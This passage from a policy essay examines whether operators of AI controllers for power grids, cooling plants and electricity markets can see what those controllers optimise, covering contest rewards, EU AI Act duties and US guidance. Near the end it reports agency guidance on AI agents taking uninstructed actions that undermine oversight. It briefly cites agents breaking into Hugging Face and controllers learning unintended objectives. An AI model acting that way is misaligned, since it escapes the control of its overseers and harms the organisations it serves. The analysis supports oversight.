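The score also leaves out the choice in the heat wave example, where the controller could save $40,000 by cutting off 20,000 homes. In the contests, failing to meet demand anywhere ends the scenario, so the controller cannot cut off a few customers and carry on. This rule is sensible for a contest, but it means nobody had to choose a value for *w*. Real operators sometimes disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid. Kelly and colleagues list this as the last and most expensive remedy, after switching lines, splitting substations and changing the output of power stations. A company using one of these controllers in an emergency would have to add the missing weight.

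The contest's score was public, but entrants could train their controllers on rewards they designed themselves. Kelly and colleagues note that a hand-crafted reward may work better in practice than the score. For example, *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (2021) adds up four rewards, for line usage, avoiding cuts to supply, the cost of actions, and closeness to a reference layout of the grid. A controller trained on this would have some reason to return switches to their earlier positions, which the contest's three-part cost does not give. An operator would need to see the training reward as well as the score, and even then the controller might have learned something else, as the CoinRun experiments suggest.

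### Putting a price on a warning

The 2021 contest paid controllers to warn a human operator before they failed. The final score was

score = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating score

A controller that kept the grid running all week got the full 100 points for alarms. If the grid failed without a valid warning, it got −200. If it had given one, it got

100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *a*

where *m* is the number of minutes between the warning and the failure, and *a* is 1 if the warning named the right one of three regions and 0.67 if it didn't. The designers thought 35 minutes was ideal. With less than 10 minutes an operator has no time to study the problem, and a warning more than an hour ahead isn't specific enough.

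A controller that warned of trouble in the right region 25 minutes before a blackout got 60 points for the alarm, compared with −200 for silence, which raised its final score for that week by 78 points. To stop controllers from sounding the alarm all day, the designers gave the imaginary operator a limited amount of attention. Each alarm used one unit, and a quiet day restored one and a half, up to a maximum of three. After three alarms in a row, a controller had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another.

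No real operators took part in the contest, so it can't show whether people would respond well to such warnings. Operators would also see fairly little, only an alarm and a region. They would learn that the controller had little confidence in its plan, which the off-switch game suggests is worth knowing, but not which cost it was trying to minimize. An operator with 35 minutes might reasonably want to know both.

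### Weights chosen by a search

The contests used different grids and let entrants choose their own rewards, which made the results hard to compare. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, tried to fix this with a standard set of simulated tasks, which they designed with grid companies. Every controller trains on the same reward:

R = α × survival + β × line loading + η × cost

The survival term has a weight of 0.1 and rewards each step that the grid keeps running. The line loading term has a weight of 0.3. It runs from −1 to 1 and falls when lines are overloaded or disconnected. The cost term runs from −1 to 0 and covers energy losses and changes to the output of power stations. Its weight is 0.3 in tasks where the controller reroutes power and 0.6 in tasks where it changes the output of power stations.

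These numbers determine how much the controller will let the cost term worsen to relieve a line. If an action improves the line-loading term by 0.1, that improvement is worth 0.03 points. A controller with a cost weight of 0.3 gains from the action as long as the cost term worsens by less than 0.1. For the second controller, with a cost weight of 0.6, the limit is half that, 0.05.

The researchers chose the weights by trying 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each and keeping the values with which the learning programs performed best. That's a reasonable way to tune a training signal, but the weights don't reflect anyone's view of how much an overload matters. An operator couldn't easily judge them herself, because the researchers rescaled each term, and "0.05 of normalised cost" means nothing in a control room. To make the overload weight useful to her, a designer would have to convert it back, for instance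 into dollars per megawatt of overload.

None of these controllers is close to running a real grid. The task is to keep a simulated grid running for a month. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, the best controller kept the grid running for 99% of the month, but only with a hand-written rule that made it do nothing when no line was close to its limit. On the larger grids in the main tests, no controller averaged more than 29%.

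Marchesini and colleagues also tested a version with explicit safety constraints, for example on how often lines could be overloaded. On the 14-substation grid, the controllers trained with constraints had worse overloads than those trained without, although an operator who saw the limit in the documentation would probably expect fewer overloads. The researchers suspect that the constraints made learning so difficult that the controllers did badly at everything. The constraint was only a penalty during training, so unlike a constraint in an ordinary optimiser, it did not restrict what the finished controller could do.

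### A controller as a list of rules

If a neural network's documentation doesn't reliably describe what the network will do, one alternative is to replace the network with something people can read. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural controller on a simulated 14-substation grid, recorded what it did when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree to the recordings. The tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the grid that lead to one of 100 endpoints, each of which gives an action.

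The tree, a simple copy of the neural controller, performed better than the original. In 100 test runs of up to three weeks, the tree reached the end in 59, the neural controller in 37, and a controller that did nothing in 3. The tree's average reward was 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the network. This is most likely because the network had not finished learning and picked at random among actions it rated about equally, whereas the tree always chose the same action in the same situation. A better-trained network might well outperform the tree.

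In one run, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, although it completed all three weeks. Dmitruka and Freivalds regard it as a candidate for advising operators and say a real deployment would need separate safety checks.

The tree is quite easy to read. Its first question is which busbar (a shared conductor inside a substation) a piece of equipment is connected to. One branch near the top covers almost 90% of the recorded cases, where the main action is to rearrange substation 8. An operator can follow the questions to find out exactly what the controller will do next, without multiplying any weights.

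But she can't find the objective there. The reward used to train the network favored spare line capacity and long survival and penalized overloads and illegal actions, but none of this appears at the tree's endpoints. She can't work it out from the switching choices either, because many other rewards would make the same choices best, which is the identifiability problem again. If the company built a new line next to substation 8, the tree's instruction to rearrange the substation would stay the same, but she couldn't judge whether it was still a good idea because she wouldn't know what the rearrangement was for.

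The tree also doesn't explain the network's choices. The two selected the same action in 78.3% of test cases, but the network mostly used how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree mostly used how the equipment was connected. The tree's rules describe the controller exactly if the tree runs the grid, but if the network runs it and the operator sees only the tree, she will predict the wrong action about one time in five.

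### Cooling plants

Cooling was the first infrastructure task that learning systems took over from people. In 2016 Google's data centres began to use a system from the AI company DeepMind that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. Staff found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so by 2018 DeepMind and Google had let the system apply them directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and picked the most efficient combination within safety limits. A local control system checked each instruction against limits the operators had set, and operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%.

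In 2022 Luo, Paduraru and colleagues described a trial outside Google, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind ran it with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, at two commercial sites. The objective was short:

minimise energy use, subject to the limits set by the facility's staff

The system cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Two sites are too few to tell what a typical building would save, but the system was tested in real, occupied buildings, unlike any of the grid controllers above.

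The case for disclosure is about as strong here as anywhere. Energy use is a single quantity in familiar units, so there are no weights to misread. The difficult trade-offs are in the limits, which the staff know because they chose them. They would still need to understand how an optimiser treats a limit. If warmer cooling water saves energy and the staff set a maximum of 8 °C, nothing in the objective keeps the system well below it. The system may run at 7.9 °C for weeks, which would surprise a technician who thinks of 8 °C as a level for emergencies. It also takes no account of anything the staff forgot to limit, such as how often a chiller starts and stops. Staff can notice both problems more easily when they see the objective written on one line.

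The staff cannot see the neural network's predictions. If it chooses an odd combination of pumps, they know the choice is meant to save energy, but not why the network predicts that it will.

Since then the technique has spread mainly through companies. Former DeepMind and Trane staff founded Phaidra, which sells learning controllers for cooling plants. In 2024 Meta reported that a learning controller had cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in one of its data centre regions. Because the controller affects both energy and water use, somebody must decide how many litres of water are worth a kilowatt-hour. Staff at a data centre in a desert, where water is scarce, might want to know that number.

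### A published objective: wholesale dispatch

Electricity markets have used published objectives for decades. AEMO's dispatch engine in Australia, a typical example, compares the cost of obeying a constraint with the penalty price for violating it.

Suppose a line is 10 megawatts over its limit. The engine can reduce output at a coal plant that charges $40 per megawatt-hour and increase it at a gas plant that charges $165, so each megawatt it moves costs $125 an hour. Because electricity spreads over all available paths, each megawatt moved takes only 0.05 megawatts off the overloaded line. Relieving the line by one megawatt costs 125 / 0.05, or $2,500 an hour. To fix the overload, the engine would have to move 200 megawatts, at a total cost of $25,000 an hour.

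PJM, which runs the largest electricity market in the United States, uses a default penalty of $2,000 per megawatt-hour for such limits in its real-time market. At that price the overload costs $20,000 an hour, so the software would leave it in place and PJM's operators would have to deal with it another way. AEMO's penalty for a limit that protects equipment is far higher, so its engine would remove the overload at a cost of $25,000. Both organisations could truthfully describe their objective as meeting demand at the lowest cost within the limits of the grid. An operator who moved from one control room to the other would need to see the penalty prices to know that the software treats those limits differently.

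Power companies can use this information to predict when their stations will run, check that they were paid correctly, and work out whether a new battery would earn enough at a particular place on the grid. They can also challenge a penalty price that seems wrong and propose a change. Researchers at the University of New South Wales have published nempy, a free program that recreates AEMO's dispatch from public data, so outsiders who doubt that the engine follows its published objective can run the program and compare the results.

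Publishing the weights that graded a trained network wouldn't let an outsider recompute its decisions in this way.

### How JPMorgan exploited the payment rules

The same openness can help people whose goals differ from what the market is designed to achieve. Between September 2010 and November 2012, a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan Chase controlled power stations in California and the Midwest that were usually too expensive to run at a profit. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that the company had used 12 bidding strategies to make money from them anyway.

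The strategies depended on make-whole payments. When a station that the operator schedules earns less from the market than it costs to run, these payments cover the difference. Without them, owners would avoid offering stations that the grid sometimes needs. In California, the registered cost of running a station at its minimum output could be up to twice the estimated real cost.

The actual strategies varied and were more complicated, but a simplified, invented example shows how the parts fit together. A power station has a minimum output of 100 megawatts. Running at that level costs $4,000 an hour, but the owner has registered the cost as $8,000. The market price is $35 per megawatt-hour.

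1. If the owner offers only the minimum output, the software sees a cost of $80 per megawatt-hour and leaves the station off.
2. The owner therefore offers another 200 megawatts for the next day at −$30, which means paying $30 for each megawatt-hour it supplies. The software now sees a total cost of 8,000 − 6,000, or $2,000, for 300 megawatt-hours. That looks like a bargain, so it schedules the station.
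3. On the day, the owner asks a very high price for the extra 200 megawatts. The operator does not use them, and the station runs at its minimum. If the owner buys back the extra power at the price it sold for, the two amounts cancel.
4. The market pays $3,500 for the 100 megawatt-hours, and the make-whole payment adds $4,500 to reach the registered $8,000. The owner makes a profit of $4,000 an hour on electricity that cost more to produce than it was worth.

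In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. It admitted the facts in the agreement but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the rules.

This is good evidence that people with enough money at stake will study an optimiser and use what they learn against it. The second step works only for someone who knows how the software adds up costs. However, the profit came from the payment rule, which a market can hardly keep secret from the companies it pays, because power station owners need to know how they will be paid before they can make an offer. For the same reason, a random rule of the kind Ederer and colleagues studied would be difficult to use. Traders could also learn by making offers every day and seeing which ones the software accepted.

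The case also provides little evidence about operators, because the people who gamed the software were sellers and the control room staff gained nothing from the scheme. California's grid operator could examine every bid, and in 2011 it changed its rules to block some of the strategies, although the traders then tried others. Its staff could make those changes only because they understood both the scheduling software and the payment rule, so hiding either from them would have helped JPMorgan.

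The better lesson for designers is to align participants' pay with the system's purpose. Paying the station its real cost, rather than up to double that, would have removed the profit in the example even if every trader knew the full objective.

### What assistants show in European control rooms

Leyli-abadi and colleagues work on a European project that includes grid companies, railways and air traffic researchers. Their framework is a design for assistants in all three kinds of control room. It lists four ways in which an assistant can support an operator through its interface:

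- Transparency: the assistant explains its advice in a form the operator can interpret.
- Exploration: she can investigate a problem herself, for example by trying out a different action.
- Animation: the assistant gets her to reflect or contribute, perhaps by asking for her plan before it shows its own.
- Mirroring: it shows her patterns in her own decisions, such as a habit of always using the same power station.

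Under the framework, operators should have a good mental model of the assistant, described as knowledge of its capabilities and limitations. That description leaves out the assistant's objective. An operator might get a sense of the objective by changing the costs in a simulated case until the advice changes, much as the operator in the heat wave example could narrow down *w*, but it would be quicker to display the number.

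GridOptions avoids part of the problem. An ordinary recommender combines several goals with fixed weights and shows the operator only the top-scoring option, which she can accept or reject. GridOptions looks for a varied set of good options and gives evidence for and against each. For example, one option might need two switching actions and leave the busiest line at 96% of its limit, a second might need five and leave it at 85%, and a third might cost €30,000 and leave it at 80%. A recommender would use its weights to choose one before the operator saw any of them. With GridOptions, she sees all three and decides how much the extra safety is worth. She still depends on the tool to find the good options and measure what she cares about.

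RTE's researchers have a more basic concern, that operators already face dozens of screens. Marot and colleagues propose a single interface, called hypervision, that organises information by task. If two lines are close to their limits and a third is due for maintenance, the operator would see three tasks in order of priority, with relevant information and recommendations for each. The researchers want the operator to remain responsible for the grid, and warn that persuasive recommendations could make people rely too much on the assistant and gradually lose their skills.

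This design would probably reduce overload, but it adds another objective, for ranking tasks and selecting relevant information. If the ranking gives too little weight to rare but serious failures, the operator may never see the warning she would once have found on the fourteenth screen. Operators should be told at least as much about the ranking rule as about the rule that recommends actions, because they can reject bad advice but can't respond to a problem the interface has left out.

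How much information an operator can use also depends on how much time she has. Air traffic planners can review an automated proposal for balancing traffic up to seven days before the flights, which leaves plenty of time to examine the weights and test alternatives. An air traffic controller directing aircraft can use only what she learned beforehand and a few items on the screen.

The table below separates the systems that act on or advise about real infrastructure from those that exist only in simulation or as designs.

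| System | Objective | Who can see it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEMO's dispatch engine (in use, sets output) | Cheapest way to meet demand, with a penalty price for breaking each constraint | Everyone | Little about the engine; bidders' real costs and plans |
| DeepMind's cooling controller (2022 trial, acted directly) | Lowest energy use within limits set by staff | The facility's staff and readers of the published account | Why the network expects a setting to save energy |
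| GridOptions (in use, advises) | Several goals at once, with no single winner | Operators see evidence for and against each option | Options that the tool did not find, and goals it does not measure |
| Learning to Run a Power Network, 2022 (simulation) | Lowest cost of losses, operation and blackouts | Everyone | The reward each entrant used for training, and what the controller learned from it |
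| Learning to Run a Power Network, 2021 (simulation) | 70% operating cost, 30% timely warnings | Everyone | The same, and how real operators would respond to the warnings |
| RL2Grid (simulation) | Weighted sum of survival, line loading and cost | Everyone | What the weights mean in dollars, and whether the trained controller respects its constraints |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds's decision tree (simulation) | None of its own; it copies a network trained to keep the grid stable | Anyone can read the tree's rules, but they do not contain the objective | The purpose of each rule |
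| RTE's hypervision assistant (design) | Show operators the most important tasks first | Depends on how RTE builds it | Possibly the rule that ranks tasks and filters information |

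## What laws and official guidance require to be disclosed

Very few laws give an operator any right to see what her controller is optimising. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes close, because it will make the vendors of some controllers write the objective down. The Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. It calls the vendor the provider and the company that uses the system the deployer. The operator on shift is usually one of the deployer's employees. (The Act also uses the word "operator", but as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses.)

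### The file that contains the objective

The provider of a high-risk system must prepare a technical file before selling the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include what the provider designed the system "to optimise for" and how much its various parameters matter. The file must also cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, the test results, and relevant changes over the system's life.

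For the invented grid controller, the entry might read "minimises fuel cost plus a penalty for unserved energy". It's less clear whether the provider must add that *w* is $1,000. "Parameters" could mean the weights in the objective, but engineers also use the word for the internal numbers of a neural network and sometimes for its inputs. A provider might argue that a sentence on the relative importance of fuel prices and demand forecasts is enough, and a regulator who wanted the number would have to ask for it. The entry also covers only the specified objective. If a trained network had learned a different objective, the test reports might reveal it, but only if the tests had included a heat wave.

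The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some products before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, kept both audiences and let smaller companies use a simplified form. Neither the deployer nor its staff has a general right to read the file. A grid company that builds its own controller is the provider, so it writes the file and can show it to its operators.

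A company that buys a controller can get the documentation by becoming the provider, which happens if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. The original provider must then hand over enough documentation to assess whether the system complies, and under the Omnibus it can be fined for refusing. But the new provider also takes on all of a provider's duties, which is expensive if the company only wants to learn one number.

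### What reaches the control room

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use given to deployers to cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and limitations, the arrangements for human oversight and, where applicable, information for interpreting its output. The list does not include what the system optimises. An intended purpose is much less specific than an objective function. For example, "balancing supply and demand at low cost" describes both a controller with a *w* of $1,000 and one with a *w* of $10,000.

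The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstance in which using the system may put health or safety at risk, and this could be more useful to operators. A provider that knows its controller will cut off 20,000 homes in a heat wave to save $40,000 would have to report this. It might write "disconnects customers when supplying them costs more than $1,000 per MWh". That would reveal the weight in roughly the form supported by the experiments with people, without publishing a formula. However, a provider that chose $1,000 without thinking about heat waves may not realise it has anything to report.

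The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who supervise the system to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. An operator could argue that this entitles her to see the weights in the objective function, because when the office heating stays off on a cold evening, she can't tell whether that is an anomaly unless she knows the weight on comfort. The provider could reply that the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that an alarm and a stop button are enough. The operator seems to have the better argument when the weights determine who loses power, but she can't rely on it until a court or regulator agrees.

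Customers are entitled to even less information. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure, so a family that lost power in the heat wave could not use it to find out why.

### Which controllers, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union changed the definition of a safety component in the Omnibus. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to optimise performance or efficiency in ways unrelated to safety does not count, unless its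 failure would endanger health and safety.

If a fault in a grid controller could leave a city without power in a heat wave, the controller would be in the high-risk category even if its vendor described it as a cost optimiser. A controller that reduces the electricity bill of an office cooling plant would probably fall outside that category.

An explanatory passage in the original Act complicates this by describing safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. An electricity market can't function without its dispatch engine. On a strict reading, then, the Act would cover a control-room alarm but not the controller that triggers it. That reading is harder to defend under the new definition, which is based on what happens when the component fails.

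The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a vendor could not avoid these duties by moving abroad (see the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Aircraft are mostly exempt, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes its aviation rules. Those rules would determine what pilots learn about a future MCAS.

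The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before that, and postponed them. The dates are now:

- **2 February 2025:** Deployers must help their staff to understand AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and companies no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.
- **2 December 2027:** The rules on technical files, instructions and human oversight begin to apply to the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure.
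- **2 August 2028:** The same rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a model, including units sold later, so a vendor that sells one controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without preparing a technical file. Control-room software often stays in use for a long time, so many operators may never supervise a controller that has a technical file. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a network, or changing *w* from $10,000 to $1,000, would count as a significant change.

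### Trade secrets

An authority that reads a technical file and notices that *w* is dangerously low can order the provider to correct the system, but it can't simply forward the file to the control room. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system of tiers, apparently for general-purpose models, in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality and the public gets a summary of the training content. An operator fits badly into such a system because she needs more information than the public does but has none of an authority's powers to demand it.

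Trade-secret law itself doesn't stop a vendor from telling her. Under the EU's 2016 directive, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor can show a weight to people who have signed a confidentiality agreement and still meet these conditions. If the grid company chose *w*, the number isn't the vendor's secret.

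The directive also allows someone who lawfully has a product to discover its secrets by observing and testing it, unless they are under a valid duty not to. An operator may therefore lawfully find *w* by repeatedly halving the range in a simulator, as long as no contract, such as her grid company's software licence, forbids it.

European courts weigh secrecy against disclosure when the two conflict. The Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) cite a 2024 decision of Germany's Federal Supreme Court on trade secrets in competition investigations. The court required disclosure to be suitable, necessary and appropriate, and weighed the needs of the investigation against commercial confidentiality. If a court applied the same test to a grid controller, an operator would have a good case for seeing *w*, which lets her predict who will lose power, but a much weaker case for seeing the source code.

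In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court decided that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. It also held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, because it wouldn't be concise and intelligible. The ruling concerns personal data, so it gives grid operators no rights. But the court's point about formulas probably applies to reward functions too, since the reinforcement learning specialists struggled to compare two small ones.

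### Guidance for control rooms

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most detailed official advice on AI in systems that control physical equipment, but following it is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, and they published it on 3 December 2025.

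The agencies advise infrastructure companies to negotiate contracts in which vendors give explicit details of AI features, and to ask for clear documentation of how the system reached its outputs. Vendors should also warn customers of any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The agencies never ask vendors to disclose the objective. A definition in the appendix mentions "human-defined objectives", but the advice itself doesn't discuss them. A grid company could still include the objective and its weights among the "explicit details" in its contract.

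The document distinguishes explainability, which concerns the reasons for a single decision, from transparency, which concerns how the whole system works. Objective functions fall mainly under transparency. The agencies encourage companies to explore tools for both, but call it an open question whether such tools are good enough for industrial control.

An explanation of an output can't replace the objective, as an extension of the agencies' own example shows. They imagine an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Suppose that replacing a part costs $5,000 and prevents a failure that would cost $500,000. A system that minimises expected cost will recommend a replacement whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. A technician who sees only the explanation "high vibration in bearing 3" will find that most of the bearings she removes had plenty of life left, and may conclude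 that the system is unreliable. If she knew the two costs, she would understand that it was designed to recommend replacements even when failure is unlikely.

NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. Its material on AI is mostly exploratory. According to the American Public Power Association, a NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations notes that the grid is growing more complex and that many new products are appearing. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI, focuses on AI's benefits for reliability. Neither document can require a vendor to disclose an objective or explain an output.

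NERC's binding cybersecurity standards have more effect on disclosure, though they aren't about AI. They require grid companies to protect information about their control systems that an attacker could use, and to limit access to people who need it. A grid controller's weights, *w*, might well qualify. The standards could therefore keep the weights off a public website, but an operator who supervises the controller clearly needs to know them.

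In 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets separate levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. In the version its drafters described in 2021, the lowest level for users requires a manual. A higher level lets users ask why the system just did something, and a still higher one lets them ask what it would do in a given situation. These levels require the system to explain its behaviour, but not to disclose its objective. However, an operator who can ask "what would you do if supplying 1 MWh cost $1,500?" can work out *w* in a few questions, if the answers are accurate.

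The clearest American duty to disclose weights comes from an electricity market rule that does not concern AI. In Order 844 (2018), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission required the market operators it regulates to include in their public tariffs their penalty factors for transmission limits and any procedure for temporarily changing them. These factors are used in ordinary dispatch software and are much like *w*, and traders as well as operators can see them. A company that wants to keep an AI dispatcher's weights secret should have to explain why they are more sensitive than these factors.

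### When is an action "uninstructed"?

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which they call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but companies that deploy agents can also use the practices. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that define their task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the organisation running the agent nor an attacker directed it, so obeying a command that an attacker hid in a web page counts as an instructed action.

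Investigators can often apply this definition without knowing the agent's objective. The agencies recommend defining each agent's security boundary and scope of action. OpenAI's agents, for example, went far outside any plausible scope when they broke into Hugging Face, regardless of what their scorer rewarded.

An action that the agent had permission to take is harder to judge. Suppose the grid controller may disconnect customers in an emergency, and it disconnects 20,000 homes. If *w* was set to $1,000, the controller followed its instructions, and investigators should question whoever chose that number. If *w* was $10,000, nobody instructed the controller to disconnect the homes, and investigators should look for a software fault, false data or a wrong learned objective. A log of the controller's actions would look the same in both cases, so investigators need a record of *w*. Even the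 second case is a control incident only if the disconnection also broke some policy or control. A company with no written policy on when the controller may disconnect customers would have to argue that it had an implicit one.

The agencies recommend preserving training environments, reasoning traces and logs of the agent's actions. For an agent built on a language model, these records would probably capture most of the objective, because the log usually begins with the agent's instructions and the training environment usually contains the scoring code. A conventional grid controller has no such written instructions. Its *w* is stored in a configuration file that someone can change in seconds, so the company should save a dated copy after every change. Otherwise, investigators would have to trust the value they find in the file after the blackout.

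### The dispute over burden and secrecy

Companies have complained mostly about the cost of the AI Act as a whole. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the European Commission to postpone parts of it by two years. The Commission said there would be no pause, but in November it proposed one. More than 100 civil society groups protested that the wider package of changes would weaken people's digital rights. The European Union said the delay in the Omnibus was justified because technical standards had arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also said it was not lowering the level of protection.

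The lack of standards is a poor reason to delay telling operators what a controller optimises, since the vendor can write this down without one. The vendors' complaint about missing standards is reasonable for accuracy, because a company can't easily prove that its controller is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure it.

The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body, proposes "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems. Such criteria could spare companies some paperwork by ruling out certain uses. Operators would still need to know the controller's objectives for the permitted uses.

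CISA and its partners tell infrastructure companies to demand openness from vendors, but also to restrict what vendors can do with operational data, which may reveal the companies' secrets. They warn that configuration data such as logic diagrams is highly valuable to attackers. A vendor could say the same of its weights. Since each side already has to trust the other with sensitive information, one confidentiality agreement could cover both.

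Lawyers may add to the secrecy after an incident. The National Law Review article, by a lawyer who advises companies on AI, recommends having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay legally privileged. That is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it could also keep the next shift from learning why the controller cut off 20,000 homes, much as the Lion Air crew didn't learn how the previous crew had saved the aircraft.

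The argument that disclosure is too burdensome is weakest for the objective itself. From December 2027, the provider of a new high-risk infrastructure controller will have to record in the technical file what the controller optimises. Copying that entry into the operators' instructions, with the weight given to each part of the objective, would add perhaps half a page. That is too little work to justify leaving it out, so a provider that refuses would have to argue that the objective must stay secret, and a confidentiality agreement would address most of that concern.
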